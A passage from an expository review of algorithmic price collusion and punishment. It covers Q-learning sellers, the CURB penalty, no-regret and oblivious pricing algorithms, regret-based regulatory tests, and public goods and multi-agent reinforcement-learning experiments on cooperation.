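Here Δ is the discounted profit a defector loses to the punishment, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the stage game. An agent that barely changed its behavior after a defection could do little harm to the defector. In the two-seller game with δ = 0.6, permanent collusion is worth 25 and a permanent price war is worth 10, so Δ is 15. Payoffs run from 1 to 16, so ε* is 0.4 × 15/15 = 0.4.

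The threshold penalty is

λ* = (r_max − r_min) / (ε* − 2e),

where e is the error rate in sorting prices into cooperation and defection. Without errors, the two sellers need a λ above 15/0.4 = 37.5. An agent that stops retaliating loses at most 15 per period in ordinary profit and saves at least 0.4λ in penalties, so above 37.5 the saving is always larger.

### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's Theorem 1 shows that, with two agents and λ above the threshold, any penal code that Q-learning settles on is trivial, meaning that the agents follow the same path whether or not someone has deviated. A separate result shows that competitive pricing remains a stable outcome under the penalty.

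The theorem doesn't guarantee that learning settles or that prices end up competitive. Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that agents may stay at non-competitive prices without punishing anyone. They also assume, based on the forced price cuts in the 2020 study, that colluding Q-learning agents follow a penal code.

The last step of the proof looks doubtful. Once an agent's behavior has settled, the penalty is the same whichever price it charges in a given period, so every estimate in its table falls by the same amount. As stated in the proof, this leaves the agent's preferred prices unchanged. Q-learning compares prices within a state, not whole strategies, so an agent could apparently keep retaliating and incurring the penalty. The proof rules this out by assuming that the agent ends up with whichever strategy is best after subtracting each one's own penalty. During training, the penalty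 varies with the agents' behavior, which may steer them away from retaliation, but the theorem doesn't describe that process.

The experiments also use much smaller penalties than the theorem requires. They measure profit in units of the monopoly profit, and payoffs in Calvano and colleagues' market span about one such unit. The theorem's threshold is at least as large as that span, but the experiments use values of λ from 0.05 to 0.5. The evidence for CURB is therefore mainly experimental.

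### Why stopping retaliation was not enough

Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB in the same simulated market, with 20 training runs of three million periods for each condition. They compared it with two rules that Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest proposed in 2023 for online platforms. Under the first, price-directed prominence, the platform uses sellers' current prices to decide which seller buyers see. Under the second, a dynamic version of the first, the platform also uses past prices.

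| Training condition | Average prices of the two sellers | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 and 1.82 | 0.882 |
| Price-directed prominence | 1.45 and 1.72 | 0.071 |
| Dynamic price-directed prominence | 1.52 and 1.57 | 0.043 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.003 |
| CURB, λ = 0.5 | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.002 |

CURB brought prices almost exactly to the competitive level at both of these penalties. A λ of 0.05 made little difference, and 0.1 only partly reduced collusion.

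The comparison puts the platform rules at a disadvantage because agents trained under a rule were tested after it was removed, whereas the figures for CURB come from the end of training, with CURB still running. The results show that agents keep pricing somewhat competitively after a platform rule ends, but they don't measure how well the rule works while it is in force.

CURB needed both the penalty on retaliation and its other half, belief injection, to bring the collusion index near zero. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly. Belief injection alone left collusion close to its level with no intervention.

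Two agents can both hold a high price without any retaliation. Suppose each seller always charges the high price, whatever the other does. Their total variation distance is 0, so they incur no penalty. Each would earn more by undercutting every month, as under the law against retaliation in the previous section, but a Q-learning agent can only find this out by undercutting. If it last did so when its rival still retaliated, it may value undercutting at 22. Even after the rival stops retaliating, that estimate stays at 22 until the agent undercuts again. Meanwhile, the agent keeps choosing the high price, which it values at 25, and becomes less likely to discover its mistake as it explores less.

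CURB corrects the estimate through belief injection. Every 100 periods, it gives each agent five made-up examples in which the agent undercuts, its rival keeps cooperating, and the agent earns the corresponding profit. If the agent expects high prices to continue afterwards, each example gives undercutting a value of 16 + 0.6 × 25 = 31. At a learning rate of 0.15, three examples raise the estimate from 22 to about 25.5. Undercutting now looks better than the high price, so the agent tries it.

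This probably also explains why belief injection had so little effect by itself. If the rival still retaliates, an agent that acts on the invented examples sets off a real price war, and its estimate of the value of undercutting falls again.

After training with the penalty alone, at λ = 0.5, the rival no longer reacted when the other agent was forced to undercut it. The undercutting agent still raised its price again afterwards, without being punished. Frick mentions a more extreme case in which agents trained with the proximal policy optimisation algorithm passed an index of 80% within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally.

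No theorem supports belief injection, and it requires the designer to know what an agent would earn at prices it isn't charging. In a simulation, the designer can calculate this from the demand formula, but a real firm would have to estimate it.

### Other markets and learning methods

With three sellers, a λ of 0.2 reduced collusion only partly, but 0.5 brought the index near zero. The theorem doesn't apply to three sellers, so this result is purely empirical. When Sivachandran and Paleja replaced the tables with deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the same values, every CURB setting they tried still reduced collusion substantially.

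In another test, the agents chose quantities instead of prices, and a defection was an unusually large output. CURB at λ = 0.5 brought the index to zero. The test compared CURB with imperfect monitoring, which Calvano and the same co-authors had studied in 2021. Under imperfect monitoring, agents see only the market price, and random changes in demand hide deviations, as in the first section's example. This made collusion harder but did not end it. The comparison isn't exact because the markets also differed in size, with an average demand intercept of 300 under imperfect monitoring and 200 under CURB.

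### Why not delete the price cut?

CURB does not restrict actions. All 15 prices remain available in every period, and only the agents' rewards and experience change.

Removing the punishing prices instead would interfere with competition, because competing sellers need them too. When one program was forced to cut its price in the 2020 study, its rival typically retaliated with a price of about 1.54, still above the competitive price of 1.47. A price floor high enough to block that response would also prevent sellers from charging the competitive price. The lowest price the programs could choose in the study was 1.43, so they could not have waged a much harsher price war, and they colluded without one.

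With the demand formula that Calvano and colleagues use, we can calculate how high a price floor would have to be to prevent collusion. Suppose two fully rational sellers charge the monopoly price and threaten a permanent price war if either deviates. In that price war, both would charge the competitive price, or the floor if it is higher.

| Lowest price allowed | Price during a price war | Critical discount factor |
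|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1.47 | 0.39 |
| 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.62 |
| 1.89 | 1.89 | 0.95 |

If a rival charges the monopoly price, a seller profits most by undercutting it at about 1.66. A price floor at that level raises the critical discount factor only to 0.62, well below the 0.95 used in the simulations. These sellers would give up the monopoly price only if the floor reached about 1.89, and buyers would then pay nearly as much as under monopoly. Q-learning programs may not behave like rational sellers, but the calculation shows that raising a harmless floor only slightly can make it harmful.

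A narrower restriction could forbid a low price only after a rival has undercut, like the law against retaliation in the previous section. CURB uses rewards to discourage roughly the same behavior, and it has a similar difficulty with honest competition. Suppose an ingredient gets cheaper for several weeks and two competing sellers both lower their prices. Each seller's low prices then follow the other's, and the total variation distance rises although neither is punishing the other. The pricing experiments kept costs and demand constant, so they don't show how often CURB would penalise sellers for this. Sivachandran and Paleja suggest that a designer could define defection to target only harmful coordination, but the designer would first have to be able to recognise such coordination.

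A firm that profits from collusion has no reason to train its own software to stop, so a regulator would probably have to require CURB and inspect the training process.

### Smaller price sets and shorter memories

Some simulations change the set of prices, mostly by adding to it. Calvano and colleagues extended their price grid down to just below cost, which allowed much harsher punishments. The index fell but stayed above 60%, even though harsher punishments should help collusion in simple theory. Dividing the original range into 100 prices instead of 15 also lowered the index, to 70%.

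*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* found a much steeper decline. Its index, which uses prices instead of profits, was 0.64 with 15 prices, 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. Training always lasted two million periods, which is almost 600 periods per table entry with 15 prices but only two with 100 prices, when the table has a million entries. The index therefore probably fell because the programs could learn less about each combination of prices. The 2020 experiments trained programs until their behavior was stable, which may explain why collusion declined less there.

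A regulator could remove actions by forcing sellers to choose from a short list of prices, but these results suggest that this may help learning programs coordinate, because they have fewer combinations to learn. *Learning to Charge More* derives conditions under which Q-learning firms get stuck at high prices on any finite price grid, so shortening the list offers no general protection. Neither set of simulations removed only the low prices that the programs used as punishment.

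Limits on memory have produced mixed results. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that they could not react to a deviation, the index fell to slightly above the level produced by the price grid alone. That level is about 12%, because the grid does not include the exact competitive price and the programs must round up to the next available one. But Calvano and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which programs chose quantities, and those with no memory and no concern for future profit restricted output even more than those that could punish.

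*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) tested whether firms could limit their programs' memory to make collusion more durable, rather than to prevent it. Ordinary Q-learning programs collude well only with the partner they trained with. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 when programs from different training runs competed. In the 2022 paper, each program observed only its own last price, so once trained it couldn't see a rival's price cut or retaliate against it. Yet collusion survived a change of partner, apparently because the programs had fewer states to learn about and relied less on one rival's behavior.

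*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) describes a prominent proposal by the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay to prohibit algorithms that base a firm's prices on those of its competitors. Such a rule would prevent programs from retaliating, but it would still permit the programs in the 2022 study, which colluded without ever seeing a competitor's price.

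## Pricing algorithms that reach high prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which prices can come close to the monopoly level even when both sellers pursue their own revenue competently and neither uses an algorithm with a threat written into it. The model's competent sellers matter because many of the programs in the previous section could be dismissed as bad learners. For example, CURB's penalty on retaliation only partly reduced collusion by itself because the agents had not discovered that undercutting was profitable, and better software would presumably have discovered this.

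### Learning without regret

One of the two sellers in the model uses a no-regret algorithm. To calculate a seller's regret, we hold its rivals' past prices fixed and find the single price that would have earned the most against them. Regret is how much more the seller would have earned per round, on average, by always charging that price. An algorithm is no-regret if this average shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rivals do.

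*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews several simple algorithms with this property. One of them, exponential weights, gives each price a weight that grows with what that price would have earned so far, then picks the next price at random with probability proportional to its weight. With k prices, n rounds, payoffs between 0 and h and a suitable learning rate, its expected regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For 100 prices and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 4% of the highest possible payoff.

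Swap regret is a stricter measure. It is how much more the seller could have gained by consistently replacing some of its prices with others, for example by charging 5 whenever it charged 6 and keeping its other prices the same. An algorithm with no swap regret also has no regret in the weaker sense.

Neither measure accounts for future retaliation. In the two-seller game from the first section, a seller that always charges the high price has a regret of 6 a month, the immediate gain from undercutting, even if undercutting would have started a price war. Two no-regret sellers therefore can't both always charge the high price.

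### A high price against a random one

In the model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1. The seller with the lower price makes the sale, and the two split it if their prices are equal. Each chooses from k evenly spaced prices, and the competitive price is at most 2/k, which is close to zero when k is large. The first seller, the learner, commits to a no-regret algorithm. The second, the optimizer, then chooses its own algorithm, and the two play for many rounds. Each can see the probabilities with which the other chose its prices.

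Suppose the optimizer ignores the learner and draws a price at random between 0 and 1 in every round. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its best price is 1/2, so a no-regret learner ends up charging about 1/2 in nearly every round. The learner earns 1/4 per round, and the optimizer, which makes the sale when its draw is below 1/2, earns 1/8. The buyer pays 3/8 on average, although the competitive price is almost zero.

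The optimizer can do better by charging high prices more often. If we treat prices as continuous, its best fixed distribution is to charge p or more with probability 1/(ep), for every p from 1/e (about 0.37) to 1. The learner then earns p × 1/(ep) = 1/e whatever it charges in that range, so it gains nothing by lowering its price. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. Each seller earns about 1/e, and the average price is 2/e, or about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figure numerically for grids of up to 200 prices.

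Their theorem is more general, but its numerical guarantees are much weaker. It covers any no-regret learner and any optimizer that earns at least as much as it would from uniform random pricing. The average price stays above some fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however fine the grid, and both sellers share the proceeds. The learner benefits because an optimizer that averages c per round must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner would have earned at least c²/8 by always charging c/2, and its no-regret guarantee means that it does about as well. For uniform random pricing, the proof guarantees the optimizer just under 1% of the monopoly revenue.

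If the learner also has no swap regret and the optimizer uses its best fixed distribution, neither can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. This challenges the common view among economists that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimize.

Punishment may still play a part. The optimizer could undercut the learner in every round and earn almost 1 at first, but it doesn't, because the learner would gradually lower its own price. That response makes undercutting less profitable, as a deliberate punishment would, although the algorithm contains no instruction to retaliate. To remove the response, a regulator would have to stop the learner from acting on what it has learned about the market, which is also how it competes.

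High prices in this model also depend on one seller not adapting. If both sellers use exponential weights, or another common no-regret algorithm that favours prices that have done well on average, prices fall to the competitive level. Prices also fall to that level if both sellers have no swap regret.

### Price tests that coincide

Many firms use much simpler software, which estimates demand from the firm's own past prices and sales, then picks the price with the highest estimated profit. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) calls a seller oblivious if its demand model leaves out competitors' prices. Such a seller cannot tell whether a rival has deviated, so it can't deliberately punish the deviation.

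In one of their simulated markets, a seller's expected sales are 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price. The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08. If both sellers test an increase of 0.10 at the same time, each loses only 0.06 in sales, rather than the 0.10 it would lose by raising its price alone, because its rival's increase adds 0.04. Both sellers therefore underestimate how much their customers care about price, and charge more.

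This is omitted-variable bias, and its size depends on how closely the two prices move together. Let r be the average change in the rival's price when the seller's own price changes by 1. If r is constant and the same for both sellers, their prices settle at 2.5/(1.6 − 0.4r).

| r | Estimated loss of sales per unit of price | Price at which both sellers settle |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 1.39 |
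| 0 | 1.0 | 1.56 (competitive) |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.08 (monopoly) |

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, prove a general version of this for sellers that run small price experiments around their current price. Under certain conditions on demand, each seller ends up pricing as if its rivals would match part of any increase, though none has agreed to match or intends to.

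Sellers' price experiments can coincide for mundane reasons. Marketplaces limit how often software can update prices, so sellers' systems work in batches. Many sellers use the same repricing service, and some repricing tools on Amazon reset prices at night, when sales are low. If sellers test independently, or if each observes all its rivals' prices and includes them in its estimates, prices converge to the competitive level. If sellers observe only some rivals, prices can settle elsewhere. In one example, small sellers that watch a dominant seller end up pricing below the competitive level, even though every pair of sellers has positively correlated tests.

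### High prices from independent tests

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) found in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that the correlation can also develop by itself. Their sellers first charge independent random prices for a while. They then stop experimenting, and in each period re-estimate demand from their own records and charge the price that looks best.

Suppose both sellers start with prices around 1.0 in the market above. Their first estimates are roughly right, and both raise their prices. Each seller's records now contain a period when both prices were low, followed by one when both were higher. The prices have become correlated, so each seller underestimates how many sales it would lose by charging more, and raises its price again. This adds to the correlation, and the process can push prices above the competitive level.

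Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above the competitive level if the sellers' starting prices are similar enough and all on the same side of that level. With two sellers, this covers at least a quarter of the possible pairs of average starting prices. They also show what happens when all sellers start from the same average price, in the limit of very little random variation and a very long run. Prices converge to the monopoly price if that average is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, and stay at the starting average if it is in between.

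Simulations based on demand estimates for apartments in the Boston area also produced high rents within a realistic amount of time. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on identical products or linear demand, but the simulations still assumed a learning rule for the landlords.

Wu and Zeevi are more sceptical. In their model, sellers add random variation to their prices, and the result depends on whether and how quickly they reduce it. If they reduce it over time, the market can settle at any price in a continuous range. In simulations where both sellers reduced it at the same rate, most runs ended above the competitive price. When the rates were very different, outcomes clustered around the competitive price. If the sellers never reduce the variation, and it is large enough relative to the effect of rivals' prices on demand, prices converge to the competitive level, although the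 continued variation costs the sellers some revenue. In simulations, prices converged to that level even when the variation was much smaller than the proof requires.

Wu and Zeevi therefore regard the high prices as "failures to learn". They argue that a seller that experiments more than its rivals learns more, so the rivals will experiment more too, until all of them experiment constantly. At that point, a seller does better by including competitors' prices in its demand model, and the market becomes competitive.

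Wu and Zeevi give only an informal argument that sellers will keep increasing their experiments, and this is the weak step in their reasoning. Two oblivious sellers near the monopoly price earn more than two well-informed sellers at the competitive price. If they suspect that better estimates would lower prices, they might prefer not to change their software. So Wu and Zeevi disagree with Baek and colleagues mostly about how long real firms keep experimenting, which neither paper measures.

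A ban on retaliation would do nothing in these markets. Brown and MacKay's proposal to stop algorithms from basing prices on competitors' prices might even make things worse, because every seller would lose the information that corrects its estimates.

### Testing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that doesn't look for threats at all. Every seller that uses a pricing algorithm would have to show, from its own sales data, that its swap regret is low. They call this calibrated regret. For a seller with cost c, it is the largest average value, over all replacement rules σ, of

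(σ(p) − c) × x(σ(p)) − (p − c) × x(p).

Here p is the price charged in a given round, σ(p) is the price the rule would replace it with, and x gives the seller's sales at each price, holding rivals' prices in that round fixed.

Suppose both sellers in the market above have no costs and charge the monopoly price of 2.08. Each earns about 2.60 per period but could have earned about 2.78 by charging 1.67 while its rival stayed at 2.08. Its regret is about 0.17, whether it kept its price at 2.08 because it feared retaliation or because it misjudged demand.

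Hartline and colleagues use swap regret because a seller with private information could collude and still pass a test based on ordinary regret. In their example, one seller can recognise buyers who place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so its ordinary regret is not positive. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it has swap regret.

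The regulator needs a record of the price in each round, the resulting sales, and the probability the algorithm gave each possible price. The test estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices from rounds in which the algorithm drew those prices. Rarer draws get more weight, so a sale at a price with a 5% probability counts 20 times. The regulator then calculates regret for every plausible cost and uses the lowest result. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is below the threshold will very probably pass, and one whose lowest plausible regret is at least twice the threshold will very probably fail.

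The original test required a seller to charge every possible price with at least some probability. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement because a seller may have good reasons to avoid certain prices. For prices the seller never charged, the new test uses the sales figures, consistent with the data, that would make the seller's regret highest. A seller passes if its regret is low even with those figures.

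### High prices that pass

A seller can pass the test while charging too much if the regulator knows little about its costs. At the monopoly price of 2.08 in the example, a seller with no costs behaves the same as a competitive seller with a cost of 0.83. If the regulator accepts any cost between 0 and 1, the seller's regret appears to be zero. The 2025 paper found the same problem with simulated Q-learning sellers, which failed the test when the cost range was narrow and passed when it extended far above their true cost. Hartline and colleagues suggest that the regulator investigate which costs are reasonable in the market concerned, which brings back some of the case-by-case inquiry that a statistical test might have avoided.

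The results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues raise a different objection. Their learner can have no swap regret, and so pass the test, even when the average price is 0.74 in a market where competition would bring it near zero. The optimizer would fail, because it earned about 0.37 per round against a learner that charges just below 1, when it could have earned almost 1 by slightly undercutting the learner every time. The test therefore works only if it applies to every seller, including those whose software only draws random prices.

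A test for ordinary regret alone might not prevent high prices, even if it is applied to every seller. The 2025 paper constructs a market in which one seller manipulates a rival that uses a common no-regret algorithm. Both earn more than they would under competition, and both have vanishing regret in the ordinary sense. Testing for swap regret instead rules out this outcome.

Overcharging may be harder to catch when it results from sellers experimenting with prices at the same time. The test estimates a seller's sales at a higher price from the rounds in which the seller charged that price. If a rival always raised its own price in those rounds, the estimate would seem to contain the same error that misled the seller, so a seller that overcharges by mistake could look competitive. To prevent this, a regulator would probably also have to check that sellers draw their test prices independently.

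### Information that learning creates

Another approach is to cut off communication between algorithms. But Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that banning all exchange of valuable information could rule out the algorithms that find competitive outcomes.

"Information" has a broad meaning here. Suppose a seller's software tends to charge 6 in weeks when the rival charges 7, and 8 in weeks when the rival charges 9, although it never sees the rival's price. The seller's own price can then be used to infer something about the rival's. If following this pattern earns more than any single fixed price would, the information has value. Algorithms can develop such patterns by learning from the results of playing against each other, without exchanging messages.

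When every player has no swap regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which each action is a best response given what it reveals about the others' actions. The 2026 paper shows that learning cannot always reach a correlated equilibrium in which this information is worthless. For any no-swap-regret algorithm, and any opponent from a broad class that moves gradually away from slightly worse actions, there are games in which play stays a fixed distance from every such equilibrium. Hartline and colleagues conclude that prohibiting all valuable information would prohibit learning to respond well, and they direct this criticism at recent American laws and bills on pricing software.

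The theorem shows that such games exist, but not that ordinary price competition is one of them. The paper cites proofs that common learning algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium in some pricing games. In those games, one seller's price reveals nothing useful about another's. A law could also forbid competitors from pooling confidential data without forbidding every pattern their algorithms might pick up. The argument is strongest against a requirement that algorithms be completely independent.

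### Whether such prices are collusion

Economists who follow Joseph Harrington, including Calvano and colleagues, use "collusion" only when a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the high price. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) instead applies "algorithmic collusion" to any price above the competitive level that algorithms reach, and cites the argument that high prices harm consumers however the algorithms reach them. It also reports Hartline's view that some of these outcomes are better described as non-competitive behavior by individual sellers.

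Under Harrington's definition, a ban on punishment targets the essential feature of collusion, and the simulated Boston landlords are not colluding. Their tenants still pay too much, so a regulator would need a separate rule for bad estimates. Under the outcome-based definition, the landlords are colluding, but the ban does not cover them. If the offence is each seller's failure to compete, the regulator does not need to identify punishments, because a seller that keeps its price high to avoid punishment has the same regret as one that does so by mistake.

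The choice also affects what sellers should be allowed to see. Oblivious sellers would make fewer mistakes if they included their rivals' prices in their estimates, but seeing those prices would also let them detect undercutting and retaliate.

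## Games in which punishment sustains useful cooperation

In the pricing games discussed so far, cooperation between sellers cost buyers money. Many other groups face the same incentives, but their cooperation harms no one outside the group. Farmers who share an irrigation channel each gain by taking more water or doing less maintenance, but all are worse off if everyone does. If the threat of punishment keeps them cooperating, a rule that removes punishment also removes this useful cooperation. Economists have measured the loss by running the same game with and without punishment.

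### Contributing to a common project

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, which appeared in a journal in 2000, put students into groups of four. In each period every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common project. The project paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token that anyone put in, so a player who contributed g earned

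20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

If all four contribute everything, each earns 32, and if nobody contributes, each earns 20. A single free rider among three full contributors earns 44 and leaves the others with 24 each. Contributing nothing earns a player the most in any one period, whatever the others do.

Half of the periods had a second stage, in which the players saw what each member had contributed and could give each of the others up to ten punishment points. Each point cut the target's income for that period by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. If the three full contributors each give the free rider one point, the free rider's income drops from 44 to 30.8, which is less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. Each punisher ends up with 23 instead of 24.

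Selfish players would not pay that token. Everyone knew that each condition lasted ten periods, so punishing in the last period could bring no later benefit, and the same reasoning then rules out punishment in each earlier period. Fehr and Gächter showed the contributions in random order, so players could not track any one member's record over time. In some sessions the same four players stayed together ("partners"), and in others the computer reshuffled the groups every period ("strangers").

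| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all ten periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all ten periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last period with punishment, 82.5% of the partners contributed all 20 tokens, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last period without it.

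These participants played both conditions in sequence, so the experiment also shows what happens when punishment is removed or introduced midway. When punishment came first, contributions dropped in the first period after it ended, and the average among strangers fell from about 12 tokens to just under 2 within eight periods. When punishment came second, contributions jumped immediately, and all six partner groups in that session contributed more in the first period with punishment than in the first period of the experiment. The students seem to have understood the new incentives immediately, whereas the pricing programs trained with CURB's penalty alone could keep their prices high after retaliation had stopped, because they hadn't discovered that undercutting was profitable.

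Punishment points went mostly to low contributors. A partner who put in at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average. Punished players who had held something back contributed more in the next period in 89% of cases among partners and 78% among strangers. Fehr and Gächter think the punishers acted out of anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a free rider after contributing generously themselves, and the median anger was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Behavior was much the same in two further sessions where no two players met twice in the same condition, so hope of a later benefit can't explain most of the punishment.

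Fehr and Gächter used a simpler price for punishment in a second experiment, published in 2002. According to Macmillan's textbook figure *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a player gave up one unit to take three from the target. Contributions again rose over time when players could punish and fell when they could not.

Punishment also destroys income. In the first period of the earlier experiment, groups earned roughly 40% less with the option to punish than without it. Partners earned more with the option from the fourth period on, and strangers only from the ninth. By the last period, the gains were about 20% for partners and 10% for strangers. Someone who looked only at the first three periods would have concluded that removing the option raised income.

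In an endless version of this game, the players could in theory sustain cooperation without the punishment points by all threatening to stop contributing forever if anyone free rides. With C = 32, D = 44 and P = 20, the formula from the first section gives a critical discount factor of 12/24 = 0.5. But carrying out this threat would also hurt the members who kept contributing. The points can target only the free rider, and they take effect in the same period, so even a player who cares nothing about the future has a reason to contribute. Without the points, a contributor can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which gives the other two contributors a reason to contribute less as well.

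### Punishing the wrong people

Punishment helps sustain cooperation only if it falls on free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods experiments with 16 comparable pools of participants around the world. In some pools, people punished high contributors as much as low ones. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* lists students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among those who often paid to punish people more generous than themselves, and contrasts them with students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich. The science journalist Begley reports in *Human Nature the World Over Not So Fast* that average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the endowment.

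In some participant pools, players punished generous players often enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found more of this punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Fehr and Gächter worked in Zurich, where conditions were favourable, so their results may overstate what a typical group would lose if it could no longer punish.

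Rand and Nowak reached a similar conclusion from an evolutionary model in which players can also opt out of the public goods game. Most theoretical models had not let non-cooperators punish cooperators. When Rand and Nowak allowed this, evolution favoured it, and punishment no longer promoted cooperation.

Another difficulty is revenge. The players in the original experiment never learned who had punished them, but punishers in real groups can seldom stay anonymous. In a 2008 experiment, Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could strike back at their punishers. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions fell sharply, and the groups earned less than groups without punishment.

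Also in 2008, Anna Dreber and colleagues studied pairs instead of groups, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Adding a third option, paying 1 to make the partner lose 4, increased cooperation but not average payoffs. The highest earners rarely punished and tended to answer defection with defection.

In a pair, a player who stops cooperating hurts only the partner who defected, so a separate, costly punishment adds little. In a group of four, stopping cooperation also hurts two bystanders. Experimenters at Harvard later found that in fixed groups of four, paying to reward contributors kept contributions as high as paying to punish free riders, and left the groups richer. Removing punishment should therefore harm a group less if its members have another way to respond to each other individually.

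### Beams in grid worlds

Researchers have studied these dilemmas by training artificial agents in simple video games. In the commons-harvesting game that Julien Perolat and colleagues introduced in 2017, agents walk around a grid and collect apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The agents first learned to collect apples so fast that the supply collapsed. Later in training they fired the beam more, which kept some of them out of the game at any moment and let the apples recover.

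The first section called this kind of beam a dedicated punishment, but here the agent that fires it also benefits, because it has one fewer competitor. It therefore has reason to hit careful harvesters as well as greedy ones. The apples recovered because fewer agents were collecting them, which is different from deterring overuse.

Cleanup, which Edward Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018, is closer to the public goods experiments. Apples grow in an orchard only if somebody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. Firing the beam in this game takes 1 point from the shooter and fines the target 50. Many researchers have since used Cleanup, including to study collusion between language-model agents.

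### Training with and without a penalty

A direct test of an action restriction would train the same agents in the same game with and without the punishment. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) did this with Q-learning agents. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 1.5 and leaves the cooperator with −0.5. With penalties, each agent also names one of its partner's possible moves. If the partner makes that move, 2 is deducted from the partner's reward and added to the agent's. A cooperator that names defection therefore swaps payoffs with a defector, earning 1.5 while the defector gets −0.5.

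Some training runs without penalties ended in mutual defection, but with penalties the agents settled on full cooperation after about 500 steps. Penalties also helped in Chicken, another game in which a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. They were hardly needed in Stag Hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the other does, because the agents earned nearly the maximum without them.

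The gap was larger in public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, where cooperation was low and unstable without penalties and exceeded 90% with them. However, the fines were very large. With 64 agents, a defector gained about 1 per round, while the fine in the most closely examined runs was 160. Even then, roughly 14 agents kept naming cooperation as the move to penalise, so punishment of cooperators continued.

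In this design the punisher also keeps the fine. Punishing doesn't reduce the group's total earnings and can make the punisher richer, the opposite of the student experiments. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) show in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* that whether agents learn to cooperate can depend on whether punishing is profitable. They trained populations of five agents with deep Q-networks in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Punishing lowered an agent's reward by 10 and its target's by 3, but an agent that punished a defector received a bonus. With a bonus of 7, a net loss of 3, no population learned to punish and all ended in defection. With a bonus of 12, a net profit of 2, every population learned to cooperate.

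Agents that punished defectors also gained reputation, and in some populations agents could choose their partners by reputation. Even there, the gain in reputation didn't make up for the small loss from punishing under the lower bonus. A regulator could apparently end this kind of cooperation by making punishment slightly unprofitable, without banning anything.

Dasgupta and Musolesi also trained a population with neither punishment nor partner selection. Its agents all learned to defect, even though they knew each other's reputations and previous moves. Populations with random partners and the higher bonus had cooperated, so removing punishment probably caused the defection. However, the punishment in those populations came with a subsidy from outside the group.

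The paper compares direct punishment, in which partners punish each other, with third-party punishment, in which uninvolved agents judge a pair. Third-party punishment led to somewhat more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together led to the most. However, total rewards were highest with direct punishment and partner selection, and lowest when both kinds of punishment were available, because those agents kept giving up reward to punish cooperators. As in the Dreber experiment, the group that cooperated most did not earn the most.

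In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) try to make agents punish defection even though punishing lowers their own reward. Each agent first trains a defection predictor, a neural network that learns which of another agent's moves would most reduce the first agent's reward. When the network rates a move as harmful, the first agent deducts reward from the other agent in proportion to the harm and loses a proportional amount of its own. It punishes another agent less often if earlier punishments haven't reduced that agent's defections.

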